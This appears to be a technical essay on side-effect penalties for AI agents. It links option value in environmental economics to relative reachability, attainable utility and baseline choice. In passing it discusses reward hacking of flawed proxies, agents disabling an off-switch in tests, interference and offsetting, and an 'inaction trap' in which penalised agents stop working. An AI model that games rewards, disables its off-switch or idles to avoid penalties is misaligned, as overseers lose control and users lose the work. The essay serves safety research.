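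Suppose the news has a 0.5 chance of arriving and the agent expects the wood to be worth 0 or 24. Its designers think the agent is probably right, but see a chance m that a valuable wood is really worth 48. If a valuable wood is worth 48, waiting is worth 29 if the news arrives and 24 if it doesn't, because the agent then keeps the wood. The average is 26.5, 12 more than the agent's own figure of 14.5, so the correct charge for clearing is 12m.

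| Chance that the model is wrong, m | Correct charge, 12m | Agent's choice | Quasi-option value by the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Clear | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | Clear | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | Wait | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | Wait | 2.5 |

Waiting lowers the payoff by 1.5 if the model is right and raises it by 10.5 if the model is wrong, so waiting is worthwhile when m, the probability that the model is wrong, is above 12.5%. The quasi-option value is the same for every m because it depends on what the agent expects to learn, not on whether its model is sound.

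Designers who can describe an error this precisely should account for it in the prior, which would make the penalty unnecessary. The penalty is insurance against errors whose likely size they can estimate but whose content they can't. For example, if past reviews found that similar agents undervalued waiting by an average of 3, a penalty of 3 is a sensible starting point. If the errors went both ways and averaged zero, the reviews would give no general reason to favour waiting.

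Research on flawed reward functions already sets penalties according to how wrong the reward is likely to be. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and measures the correlation ρ between the written reward and the true one in the situations that policy encounters. It then penalises the agent for visiting situations in different proportions from the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead optimises for the worst-case true reward with the same correlation, which leads to a slightly different penalty with a different strength. The table assumes a written reward with a standard deviation of 1.

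| Correlation ρ | Laidlaw and colleagues, √(1 − ρ²) | Liu and colleagues, √(1 − ρ²)/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.90 |

Both strengths fall to zero when the written reward is perfect, as they should if the penalty is insurance against a bad model. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty improved the true reward in all four of their realistic settings, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation. But it penalises unfamiliar behaviour, not lost options. If the base policy routinely clears woods, the agent's penalty for clearing another is small. Designers also need some information about the true reward to estimate ρ, and a high correlation in familiar situations doesn't show what the correlation will be in unfamiliar ones.

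Penalties based on random auxiliary rewards have an advantage as a safeguard against errors in the agent's model, because they don't come from the agent's prior and so may protect things it omits. Their strength should depend on how often the model has been wrong and how much damage its errors could do. Marklund and colleagues offer a scale for the damage, which runs from the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent down to the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want. A broken vase is a very small loss on this scale, so it justifies only a weak penalty. Designers can weaken the penalty as independent tests show that the model is sound, but not because the agent has grown more confident.

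## Weighing competing irreversibilities and the cost of inaction

So far, waiting has kept every option open, and only clearing has been irreversible. But waiting can be just as irreversible if a permit lapses or a buyer withdraws in the meantime, because the chance to act is then lost.

Suppose the agent needs a permit to clear the wood, and the permit lapses during the wait with probability q. If the wood turns out to be worth 24, the lapse doesn't matter, because the agent would keep the wood anyway. If the wood turns out to be worthless, the agent can collect the 10 from clearing only if it still has the permit. When the news is certain to come, waiting is therefore worth

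½ × 10(1 − q) + ½ × 24 = 17 − 5q

Clearing now is worth 16, so waiting is worse once q exceeds 0.2. The quasi-option value of waiting falls from 5 to 5(1 − q). If the news arrives in time only with probability p, waiting is worth 12 + 5p(1 − q), and the agent should wait only if p(1 − q) is above 0.8. A 90% chance of timely news and a 90% chance of keeping the permit give 0.81, just above that threshold.

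In longer tasks, the permit might lapse with probability h at each step. The weight on the news then becomes γp(1 − h) / (1 − γ(1 − p)(1 − h)). With γ = 0.996 and p = 0.01, the weight is 0.71 if the permit never lapses and 0.41 if h is also 0.01.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Economists who study pollution routinely face this problem, because doing nothing means continuing to pollute. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two opposing irreversibilities. Forcing power stations to install filters has a sunk cost, because society can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Acting early also has a sunk benefit, because it prevents irreversible damage. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Ignoring the sunk cost biases it towards acting now, and ignoring the sunk benefit biases it towards waiting.

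In Pindyck's example, a society can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, either now or in ten years. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year today. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. The discount rate is 4%, and the pollutant decays at 2% a year.

Ordinary analysis favours acting now by $0.5 billion. But waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs, mainly because there is a 50% chance that the society will never need to pay. It also adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion. Small changes to the example reverse this result.

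| Version of the example | Policy cost saved by waiting, $ billion | Damage added by waiting, $ billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| The pollutant decays half as fast | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| The society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

In the third row, the worse outcome has become worse, yet the case for waiting is stronger. If damage turns out to be high, the society will adopt the policy after ten years anyway, so it would not regret having adopted it now. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the society would regret having paid for the policy if damage turned out to be low. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The same principle applies to the clearing example, where the quasi-option value comes only from the cases in which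 the wood is worthless.

In the earlier *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), society can act at any moment, and more uncertainty always leads to more delay. Adopting a policy commits society to lower emissions permanently, while waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. In one example, where the pollutant never decays, society should act at once if the pollutant's future level is certain. With moderate random changes in that level, it should wait until 6.74 million tons have built up, and with changes four times as large, until 16.21 million tons. Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to treat all policy costs as sunk. The argument also depends on each short delay doing little harm, which isn't true when a permit can lapse overnight.

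### What decides which side wins

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes a similar tension and separates it from the effects of risk aversion. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent. They may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment is wasted. They can't fully do both, because cutting emissions takes equipment.

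According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk cost, but can call for either lower or higher emissions if part of the cost is sunk. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, add that the result depends on how quickly the greenhouse gas decays and the equipment used to cut emissions wears out. An irreversibility changes today's choice only if someone might later want to undo that choice. Permanent pollution, for example, had no effect in Kolstad's climate simulations. Pommeret and Prieur explain that Kolstad represented it by a rule that emissions can't be negative, and that negative emissions were never optimal in the simulations.

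In Pommeret and Prieur's model, an economy profits from every ton it emits and can pay once for a clean-up. If the clean-up is cheap, the economy should pollute more than a planner who ignored both irreversibilities (the sunk cost of the policy and the permanence of pollution) would, because it can fix the problem later, but if the clean-up is expensive, it should pollute less. The two effects cancel at a price of about $10 a ton, and Pommeret and Prieur estimate the real price at $27.28, which favours polluting less. In their conclusion they attribute this result to the sunk cost of the policy, but in their calculations it comes from the permanence of pollution. Greater uncertainty also delays the clean-up in their model, so the same uncertainty can justify both polluting less and waiting longer to clean up.

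Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, study a pollutant whose level changes randomly. When the changes are small, either irreversibility can dominate, depending on the cost of cutting emissions, the discount rate and the pollutant's decay rate. When the changes are large enough, society should cut emissions at once, because expected damage grows with uncertainty while the cost of the cut stays the same.

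This differs from Pindyck's result for an uncertain pollutant level because the two models treat randomness differently. In Pindyck's model, the size of the random changes doesn't depend on the amount of pollution, whereas in Saphores and Carr's it grows with the amount of pollution, so cutting emissions also reduces the risk.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) found that the permanence of greenhouse gases mattered more than the permanence of equipment, especially if lower emissions made a catastrophe less likely. Pommeret and Prieur report that a 2003 version of this work reached the opposite conclusion. The two irreversibilities can also favor the same choice, because a polluting power station is itself a sunk investment. *To build or not to build?* finds that a rising carbon tax reduces investment in such assets, which lowers emissions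 in the short term.

None of these models supports a general rule that doing nothing is the cautious choice. To know which irreversibility matters more, a planner has to estimate how quickly damage fades, how much it would cost to repair, and how much of the cost of acting is recoverable.

### Comparing with the starting state

This problem arises in penalties for AI agents through the choice of baseline, the b in d(s′; b). The designer has to decide what the world would have been like without the agent's action, and the penalty leaves out any options missing from that baseline.

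The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world called Sushi to test what happens when the environment also changes on its own. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal elsewhere, and it can get there in the same number of moves whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

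If the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is still there. The agent receives a penalty for this loss relative to the starting state, even though it did nothing to the dish. The agent took the sushi away with either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, a behaviour called interference. An agent without any penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

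The unreachability penalty didn't cause interference, but only because it was always at its maximum, as in Box, so the agent had nothing to gain by saving the sushi.

The starting state did better as a baseline in the off-switch test, where the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with that baseline. They suspect this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues saw the same behaviour only with λ above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues tried values up to 300.

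### Comparing with doing nothing from the outset

A designer can avoid interference by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty when this happens. With this baseline, agents scored near the optimum in the Sushi environment under all the penalties.

A different fault appears in a second conveyor-belt world, where a vase will break at the end of the belt and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. An intact vase differs from that baseline, so the agent receives a penalty at every step after the rescue. Once it has collected its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break to avoid further penalties. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

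Every penalty that counted gains as well as losses led to offsetting. Undiscounted penalties that counted only losses avoided it, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues test for the same two faults in grids called Interference and Offset.

Random events add another difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when they would knock over the vase, and avoid breaking it itself the other 90% of the time. To do both, it has to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, not just on average. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

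### Comparing one step at a time

Stepwise inaction compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that moment, taking its earlier actions as given. The agent receives only one penalty for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whatever the agent did, so the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers can fix this with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from the state after its action and once from the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment and miss anything that happens after it. In the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna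 and colleagues instead use a discounted average over all later steps:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) · Σ over k of γ^k · V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state after k steps of doing nothing. If γ = 0.99, the penalty for a vase that will break two steps later is 0.99² ≈ 0.98 times the penalty for breaking it immediately.

Rollouts still fail in the Door example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for opening the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent can walk away without further penalty. A penalty that counts gains would even discourage it from closing the door, because that would save the vase.

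The table shows whether an agent with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty behaves well. The first two columns of results come from experiments and the last from reasoning about the example.

| Baseline | Sushi: leaves the dish alone | Belt: leaves the rescued vase safe | Door: closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the outset | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
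| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues favoured a stepwise inaction baseline, but by 2020 they recommended a baseline of inaction from the outset, because offsetting can be desirable, as when an agent closes a door it has opened. Whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect being undone was part of the agent's task. They suggest using the task reward to make this distinction. An agent rewarded for every state in which the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off the conveyor belt, has no reason to put it back.

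### What a zero penalty for inaction hides

With either inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever is lost as a result. Krakovna and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent doesn't cause those losses, so they aren't side effects of its actions. That is a reasonable rule about responsibility, but quasi-option value depends on which choices remain, regardless of who or what removed the others.

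The clearing example with a permit shows what the rule leaves out. Suppose the news is certain to come, the auxiliary rewards are the owner's two possible objectives, and the agent counts only what it earns before the news. If the wood is valuable, clearing loses 14 compared with waiting. If the wood is worthless, clearing gains 10q, because waiting risks losing the permit. The average penalty for clearing depends on how the designer treats that gain.

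| Chance that the permit lapses, q | Value of waiting | Gains offset losses | Gains ignored | Gains penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

Clearing yields 6 today, so the agent clears only if the penalty is below 6. If gains offset losses, the penalty falls below 6 once q exceeds 0.2, which is when the agent should clear. Relative reachability ignores gains, and a penalty that ignores them here keeps the agent waiting however likely the permit is to lapse. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains, so its penalty for clearing rises as waiting becomes more dangerous.

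When doing nothing would destroy many options, a penalty measured against inaction can also fail to discourage smaller losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, with its penalty measured against a stepwise inaction baseline. The agent would crash if it stopped acting at any point. Spilling coffee in the car loses no options compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

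### Why designers can't simply remove the baseline

The future-task reward works without a baseline because it rewards the agent for every task that is still possible. This gives the agent a reason to stop anything that closes off options, including other people's ordinary activities.

Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, when its only reward is for preserving future tasks, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. They apply this definition to a world with two states, which will move permanently from one to the other unless the agent prevents it. The agent will prevent the change unless the probability that someone will want the new state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times the probability that someone will want the old one. With γ = 0.99, such an agent would stop a neighbour from clearing their own wood unless cleared land was at least 100 times as likely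 to be wanted as the wood.

In the Sushi experiments, the exact future-task agent interfered in every episode until a baseline was added, which eliminated the interference. In the neural-network version, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The baseline did not change side effects in the other grids.

An economic planner would count the meal as a benefit to the person eating it, so it wouldn't need a special rule to let them eat the sushi. The future-task reward includes only what the agent could do later, so it counts the meal only as a loss. The baseline compensates for that omission, but it also hides real losses from inaction.

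### Possible repairs

A designer could penalize both choices for the options they destroy, relative to a world in which every option is still open. In the permit example, the penalty is then 7 for clearing and 5q for waiting. The agent compares 6 − 7 = −1 with −5q and clears if q exceeds 0.2. But in Sushi, every option is open only if nobody has eaten the dish, so this reference would lead the agent to interfere again. The designer has to limit the penalty to options that the agent is responsible for keeping.

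Another repair is to replace doing nothing with a competent default policy. For the driving agent, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they warn that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. In the permit example, the default could be renewing the permit. Suppose renewal costs 0.5 and the permit would otherwise lapse with probability 0.5. The last two columns show the agent's score for each action under a penalty on absolute changes in attainable utility.

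| Action | True value | Score with doing nothing as the baseline | Score with renewing as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 16 | 6 − 9.5 = −3.5 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Wait without renewing | 14.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Renew and wait | 16.5 | −0.5 − 2.5 = −3 | −0.5 |

When the baseline is doing nothing, the agent penalises itself for renewing the permit and chooses the worst of the three actions. Changing the baseline to renewal makes it choose the best, but the designer has to know that the permit needs renewing. A default policy therefore protects only the opportunities that someone has thought of.

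The designer could also give the permit an explicit value. If the news arrives with probability p, a permit is worth 5p in the second period, so the agent should give up as much as 5pq to stop it from lapsing. Unlike a fixed charge, this value is zero when no news is coming. An agent that plans over its beliefs does the same calculation without a separate term, as long as its model includes the date or probability of the lapse.

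### Reference actions and the inaction trap

Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply the same kind of comparison to individual people in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a reference action would have. The designer can choose the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. The agent's reward is the outcome minus λ times the probability of harm.

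In one example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average it harms half the patients compared with medication. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to a quarter. The switch lowers the outcome by 0.25 per patient and the second harm rate from a half to zero, so the agent switches if λ, the weight on the harm rate, is above 0.5.

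The reference action can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. In the second round, surgery has the higher total even though it harms two patients, so at least one of the others must do worse on medication, a loss the penalty doesn't count. Nobody observes how the same patient would have done under both treatments, so Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two outcomes are correlated, and they recommend trying a range of values.

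A penalty can also train an agent to do nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies language-model agents that learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same task reward, so the agent can learn only from the penalty. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. When they trained agents on a penalty without any reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run.

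Penalties with an inaction baseline have the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness, no policy earns more of their future-task reward than the baseline policy. This rules out interference, but it also means that an agent with no other reward can't earn more than it would by doing nothing.

Li and Shi's remedy is to keep the outcome reward as the main signal and penalise only specific bad actions that a program can check. They also reward the corresponding good action, such as meeting a required precondition, and include some demonstrations of it early in training. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, their agent committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained only on outcomes. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it wasn't avoiding violations just by being passive. Both agents rarely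 completed a task, so this is better evidence about avoiding harm than about completing tasks.

They advise designers never to penalise an agent for failing to act, because a penalty for lack of progress is easiest to avoid by taking no steps. This seems to rule out penalising an agent for letting a permit lapse. But they also allow credit for good actions, so a designer can instead reward the agent for renewing the permit. That reward should be no larger than the value of keeping the permit, or the agent will pay to renew permits that nobody will use.

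## Finding where expected learning should reduce caution

Waiting was risky in the permit example because it could destroy an option. In the economists' reversal results, a decision-maker who expects to learn more should take more of the irreversible action now, even though waiting would destroy nothing.

### Comparing two amounts of information

The irreversibility effect compares two situations with the same decision-maker, prior, payoffs and available actions. They differ only in what the decision-maker will learn before the second decision. In Graham-Tomasi's statement of the effect, the best first choice under a better source of information leaves open at least as many later choices as the best first choice under a worse one.

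One source is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, does at least as well with it as with the other. A survey of the wood that is right 90% of the time is more informative than one that is right 75% of the time, because anyone could turn the first into the second by reversing about 19% of its results at random. The better survey also moves beliefs further, taking a prior of 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.25 or 0.75, although the average belief is still 0.5 in both cases.

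*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that the effect always holds for a permanent yes-or-no choice. Better information can't change the value of acting now, because acting leaves no later decision to inform, and it can't lower the value of waiting. So if waiting was best with poor information, it is still best with good information.

For choices of degree, Epstein gives a more general condition. Let a be the amount the agent chooses now, c the amount it chooses later, θ the unknown fact and q the agent's probabilities for θ when it makes the later choice. The most it can then expect is

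J(a, q) = max over c of Σ over θ of q(θ) · U(a, c, θ)

Let Jₐ be the slope of J in a, which is how much one more unit now adds to that expected value.

- If Jₐ is a convex function of q, more information raises the best a or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ is concave in q, more information lowers the best a or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ is neither, some improvements in information raise the best a and others lower it.

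Better information spreads the agent's later beliefs further apart. When the value of one more unit now is a convex function of those beliefs, the spread raises its average, by Jensen's inequality, so the agent should choose more units now.

Epstein applies the condition to a planner who can pave any fraction of some farmland now and more of it later, but can't turn roads back into farms. Here a is the land left as farms, and Jₐ is the value of an extra hectare of it. That value is the hectare's expected later benefit if the planner will want to keep it, and zero if the planner will want to pave it anyway. Jₐ is the larger of these two values, so it is convex, and a planner who expects better information should pave less. This holds even though the planner can choose how much to pave and the benefits are nonlinear, because today's paving affects the later payoff only by limiting what the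 planner can choose.

### Damage that accumulates

The result can change if later payoffs depend directly on how much the agent did earlier. Ulph and Ulph (1997) show in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, because damage depends on the total stock of greenhouse gases.

In an example with the same structure, an agent fells a hectares of a large wood now and c hectares later, and it can't replant. Felling earns 6a − a²/2 now and 6c − c²/2 later. The damage is θ(a + c)²/2, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The table compares an agent that learns θ between the two periods with one that never does.

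| Felled now | Expected total without news | Expected total with news | Gain from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 17.33 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 18 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 8 |

Without news the agent should fell 2 hectares now, and with news it should fell 3.

News makes early felling less dangerous because the agent can fell less later if the damage turns out to be high. Suppose it has felled 2 hectares. Without news it will fell 2 more, so each extra hectare now adds expected damage of 1 × 4 = 4. With news it will fell 6 more if felling is harmless and only 0.67 if it is harmful, so each extra hectare now adds damage of 0 or 5.33, an average of 2.67. Felling another hectare after the first 2 earns about 4, so an agent that expects news should fell more than 2 hectares early on.

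The ban on replanting still favours caution, but the effect of expecting news can outweigh it. Suppose instead that θ is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The average is still 1, so an agent without news again fells 2 hectares. An agent that expects news would fell 5 if it could replant r hectares later at a cost of 6r + r²/2. Under the ban it fells 3, which is still more than the agent without news fells.

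The wood example uses invented numbers, but Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical model of global warming to include learning and irreversibility. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions less now.

The last column of the table shows why this is consistent with quasi-option value, which can't be negative. Clearing a wood destroys the whole gain from news, but when the agent can fell any amount, the charge must reflect how the gain changes with each extra hectare. Here the gain is always positive but rises with felling, by 1.5 per hectare at the best amount of 3 hectares, so the correct charge is −1.5 per hectare, a subsidy. Graham-Tomasi makes the same distinction, defining the correction for graded choices as a difference between marginal values of the resource, not as a value of information. Hanemann notes that some conclusions about option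 value need modifying when development can take any level.

### Objectives that are curved

A second kind of reversal depends on the shape of the objective. A decision-maker is risk-averse if each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, so that they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. If v is the utility function and primes mark its successive derivatives, economists measure this by

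absolute risk aversion = −v″/v′

absolute prudence = −v‴/v″

Prudence measures how strongly a future risk makes someone set more aside today.

Epstein considers someone who divides a fixed sum among three periods. Saving keeps options open because money already spent can't be used later. In the table, first-period savings carry over unchanged, and second-period savings are multiplied by either 4 or ¼, with equal odds. "News" means the person learns which multiplier will apply before making the second period's decision. The table's percentages come from applying Epstein's model to these invented returns.

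| Utility of spending x | Prudence divided by risk aversion | Share saved at first, no news | Share saved at first, with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 3 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| log x | 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| −1/x | 1.5 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Expecting news affects saving in two opposing ways. News is more useful to someone with more left to allocate, which is a reason to save. But news also helps the person use their savings better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. With utility −1/x, a period with little to spend is so bad that the second effect is larger. The changes are small even though the returns differ by a factor of sixteen, so a reversal in direction need not be large.

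Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find the same threshold for a product that may turn out to be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and a fraction of what they consume in the first remains in the environment. Damage in the second period is an unknown number times the accumulated total. Better information leads people to consume less in the first period only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

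They explain the factor of two through a wealth effect and a precautionary effect. Better information lets people adjust their later consumption, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. Risk aversion determines the strength of this wealth effect. But people who respond more to what they learn also face a more variable future, and prudence determines how much they give up now to prepare for it.

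The condition is exact if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. For larger risks, Gollier and colleagues get a definite answer only for utility functions whose risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion, changes linearly with consumption. For any other utility function, they show that better information can raise early consumption in one setting and lower it in another.

In their numerical example, two equally likely messages shift the probability of high damage up or down from one half, by as much as 0.2. With a square-root utility function, replacing useless messages with the most informative ones lowers early consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also can't reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays. With a logarithmic function, information affects early consumption only when that constraint binds. With a more strongly curved function like −1/x, information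 raises early consumption if there is no constraint. With the constraint, a little more information can lower or raise it.

It is hard to say which case is typical. In the standard models, expected learning favors more caution only if relative risk aversion is below 1, and Gollier and colleagues report estimates of it ranging from 0.1 to 100. They also suggest that some climate studies found almost no effect of learning because they assumed logarithmic utility.

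### Options that make news less useful

In the third reversal, keeping more options makes information less valuable. *On the Irreversibility Effect* (Freixas and Laffont, 1984) gives a numerical example. An agent decides how much of a resource to keep and can later use any amount up to that. Keeping up to 7.85 units costs nothing now, and each further unit costs 1.25. The later benefit of using x units is equally likely to be 2x or 1 − cos x, which oscillates between 0 and 2. Solving the example gives 8.90 units as the best amount to keep without information and 7.85 with perfect information.

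This happens because of the wave. If the agent keeps 6.28 units, using all of them is best under the first benefit function and worthless under the second, so information is worth 1. If it keeps 9.42, using all of them is best under both, so information is worth nothing. The extra units therefore help an uninformed agent more than an informed one.

The same thing can happen without a wave. Suppose that in the second period of the clearing example, the agent can also thin the wood. Thinning pays 9 if the standing wood would be worthless and 20 if it would be valuable. Without news, thinning is worth 14.5 on average, more than the 12 from keeping the wood. With news, the agent never thins, so waiting is still worth 17. The new option halves the quasi-option value, from 5 to 2.5. But relative reachability now counts three states instead of two, so its penalty for clearing rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

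*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the conditions under which an extra action makes information more valuable whatever the decision-maker's prior. The new action must be best for some beliefs, and the same old action must previously have been best for all of those beliefs. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can put an injured hand in a cast or do nothing, and is then also allowed to operate. Surgery replaces only the cast, and only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, so a diagnosis becomes more valuable. If the new action is instead a compromise, such as rehabilitation exercises, it replaces the cast for some beliefs and doing nothing for others, so a doctor who is unsure can prescribe the exercises and learn less. Thinning the wood is also a compromise of this kind.

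### How rare the reversals are

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists had overstated the importance of these cases. Epstein's condition is sufficient for more information to favour caution, but they argue that it is not necessary, and they say the same of the conditions of Gollier and colleagues and of Freixas and Laffont. When they change the part of the wavy benefit function beyond 6.28 units, the irreversibility effect returns even though Freixas and Laffont's condition is still not met.

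Part of this disagreement is about what "necessary" means. Gollier and colleagues ask what must be true for every improvement in information to favour caution, whereas Narain and colleagues ask what must be true for one particular improvement to do so. For a given agent, one improvement can favour caution even if a different one would reduce it. A designer who knows exactly what the agent will learn can therefore calculate the effect directly, but a rule that covers all future corrections needs the stricter condition.

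Narain and colleagues also dispute one of Epstein's apparent reversals, in which a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price before hiring can make the firm order more machines, even though it can't return them. Suppose output is the fourth root of machines times the square root of labour, and the price will be 0 or 2 with equal odds. The firm should then order four times as many machines if it will learn the price before hiring as it would otherwise. Narain and colleagues reply that the larger order is the flexible choice here, because it gives the firm a wider range of possible outputs. When workers can easily replace machines, a smaller order gives the wider range, and the firm should then order fewer machines if it expects to learn the price before hiring.

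They accept two true violations, the wavy benefit function and the savings problem, but consider both unusual. Benefit functions are rarely wavy. For the savings problem, they ran simulations using preferences that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven spending over time. News reduced saving only when people strongly disliked uneven spending, whatever their attitude to risk.

Their reply is persuasive about the wavy function and the machines. But they don't discuss accumulating damage, and the felling example doesn't depend on a wavy function or a dislike of uneven rewards. A later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005), says that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. In the felling example, that value increases with felling. One could call felling the flexible choice for that reason, but then "flexible"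 would no longer mean having more options, and options are what reachability penalties count.

### A general theorem

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, replace Epstein's condition on J with one that a designer can check on the payoff U itself. Subscripts mark derivatives. The condition is that there are functions d and M of a and c, but not of θ, such that for every θ

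U_ac + d · U_cc = M · U_c

Here d is how much the best later choice changes when the agent does one more unit now. The condition holds whenever the payoff is linear in the unknown quantity, as in the felling example. If it fails, the effect of information is ambiguous, even for small changes in beliefs. When it holds and the later choice is a single number, more information raises the best a if M + d_c is positive and lowers it if negative.

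In the felling example, M and d_c both equal 1/(a + 6), so the sum is positive and news favours more felling. For accumulating damage in general, let G be the later benefit and D the damage as a function of the total. The answer then has the same sign as

[2 · (−G″/G′) − (−G‴/G″)] + [2 · D″/D′ − D‴/D″]

The first bracket is twice G's risk aversion minus its prudence, the same comparison that Gollier and colleagues found. The sum is positive with quadratic functions but negative with certain square-root functions, so damage that accumulates doesn't always cause a reversal.

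Salanié and Treich explain the theorem in terms of the harm mistakes cause. A decision-maker who expects better information will make fewer mistakes later, so they can accept a first choice that makes each mistake more harmful. Felling more now is such a choice, because a wrong decision about the next hectare does more harm when damage is already high. Expected learning can therefore justify choices that look less flexible.

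The theorem also shows how much the classic result depends on a strict prohibition. Salanié and Treich replace the ban on replanting in Arrow and Fisher's forest example with a cost that rises smoothly. The effect of learning then depends on the third derivatives of that cost, and learning has no effect when the cost is quadratic. Many of an AI agent's actions are similar, since people can repair the damage at some cost.

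### The predicted errors

The table translates these results into features of an agent's task. The last column applies to an agent that already counts expected damage and has a penalty that always favours keeping more options, but doesn't plan for new information.

| Feature of the task | What more information favours | Predicted error of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent yes-or-no choice | More caution | Right direction, possibly the wrong size |
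| Graded actions that only limit later choices | More caution | Right direction, possibly the wrong size |
| Damage that depends on a running total, with room to cut back later | Often less caution | Does too little early on |
| A fixed budget and a reward that falls steeply when little is spent | Less saving | Holds back too much of the budget |
| Early purchases that make later adjustments more productive | Larger purchases | Buys too little |
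| A compromise that is fairly good under every objective | Less concern about losing it | Charges too much for the loss |
| Damage that people can repair at a rising cost | Either | No general prediction |

An agent that sends messages to customers fits the third row if customers' annoyance depends on the total number of messages. If the agent will soon learn how much they mind, it can send more now and stop later. An agent that buys computing capacity before it knows the demand for a service could fit the fifth row.

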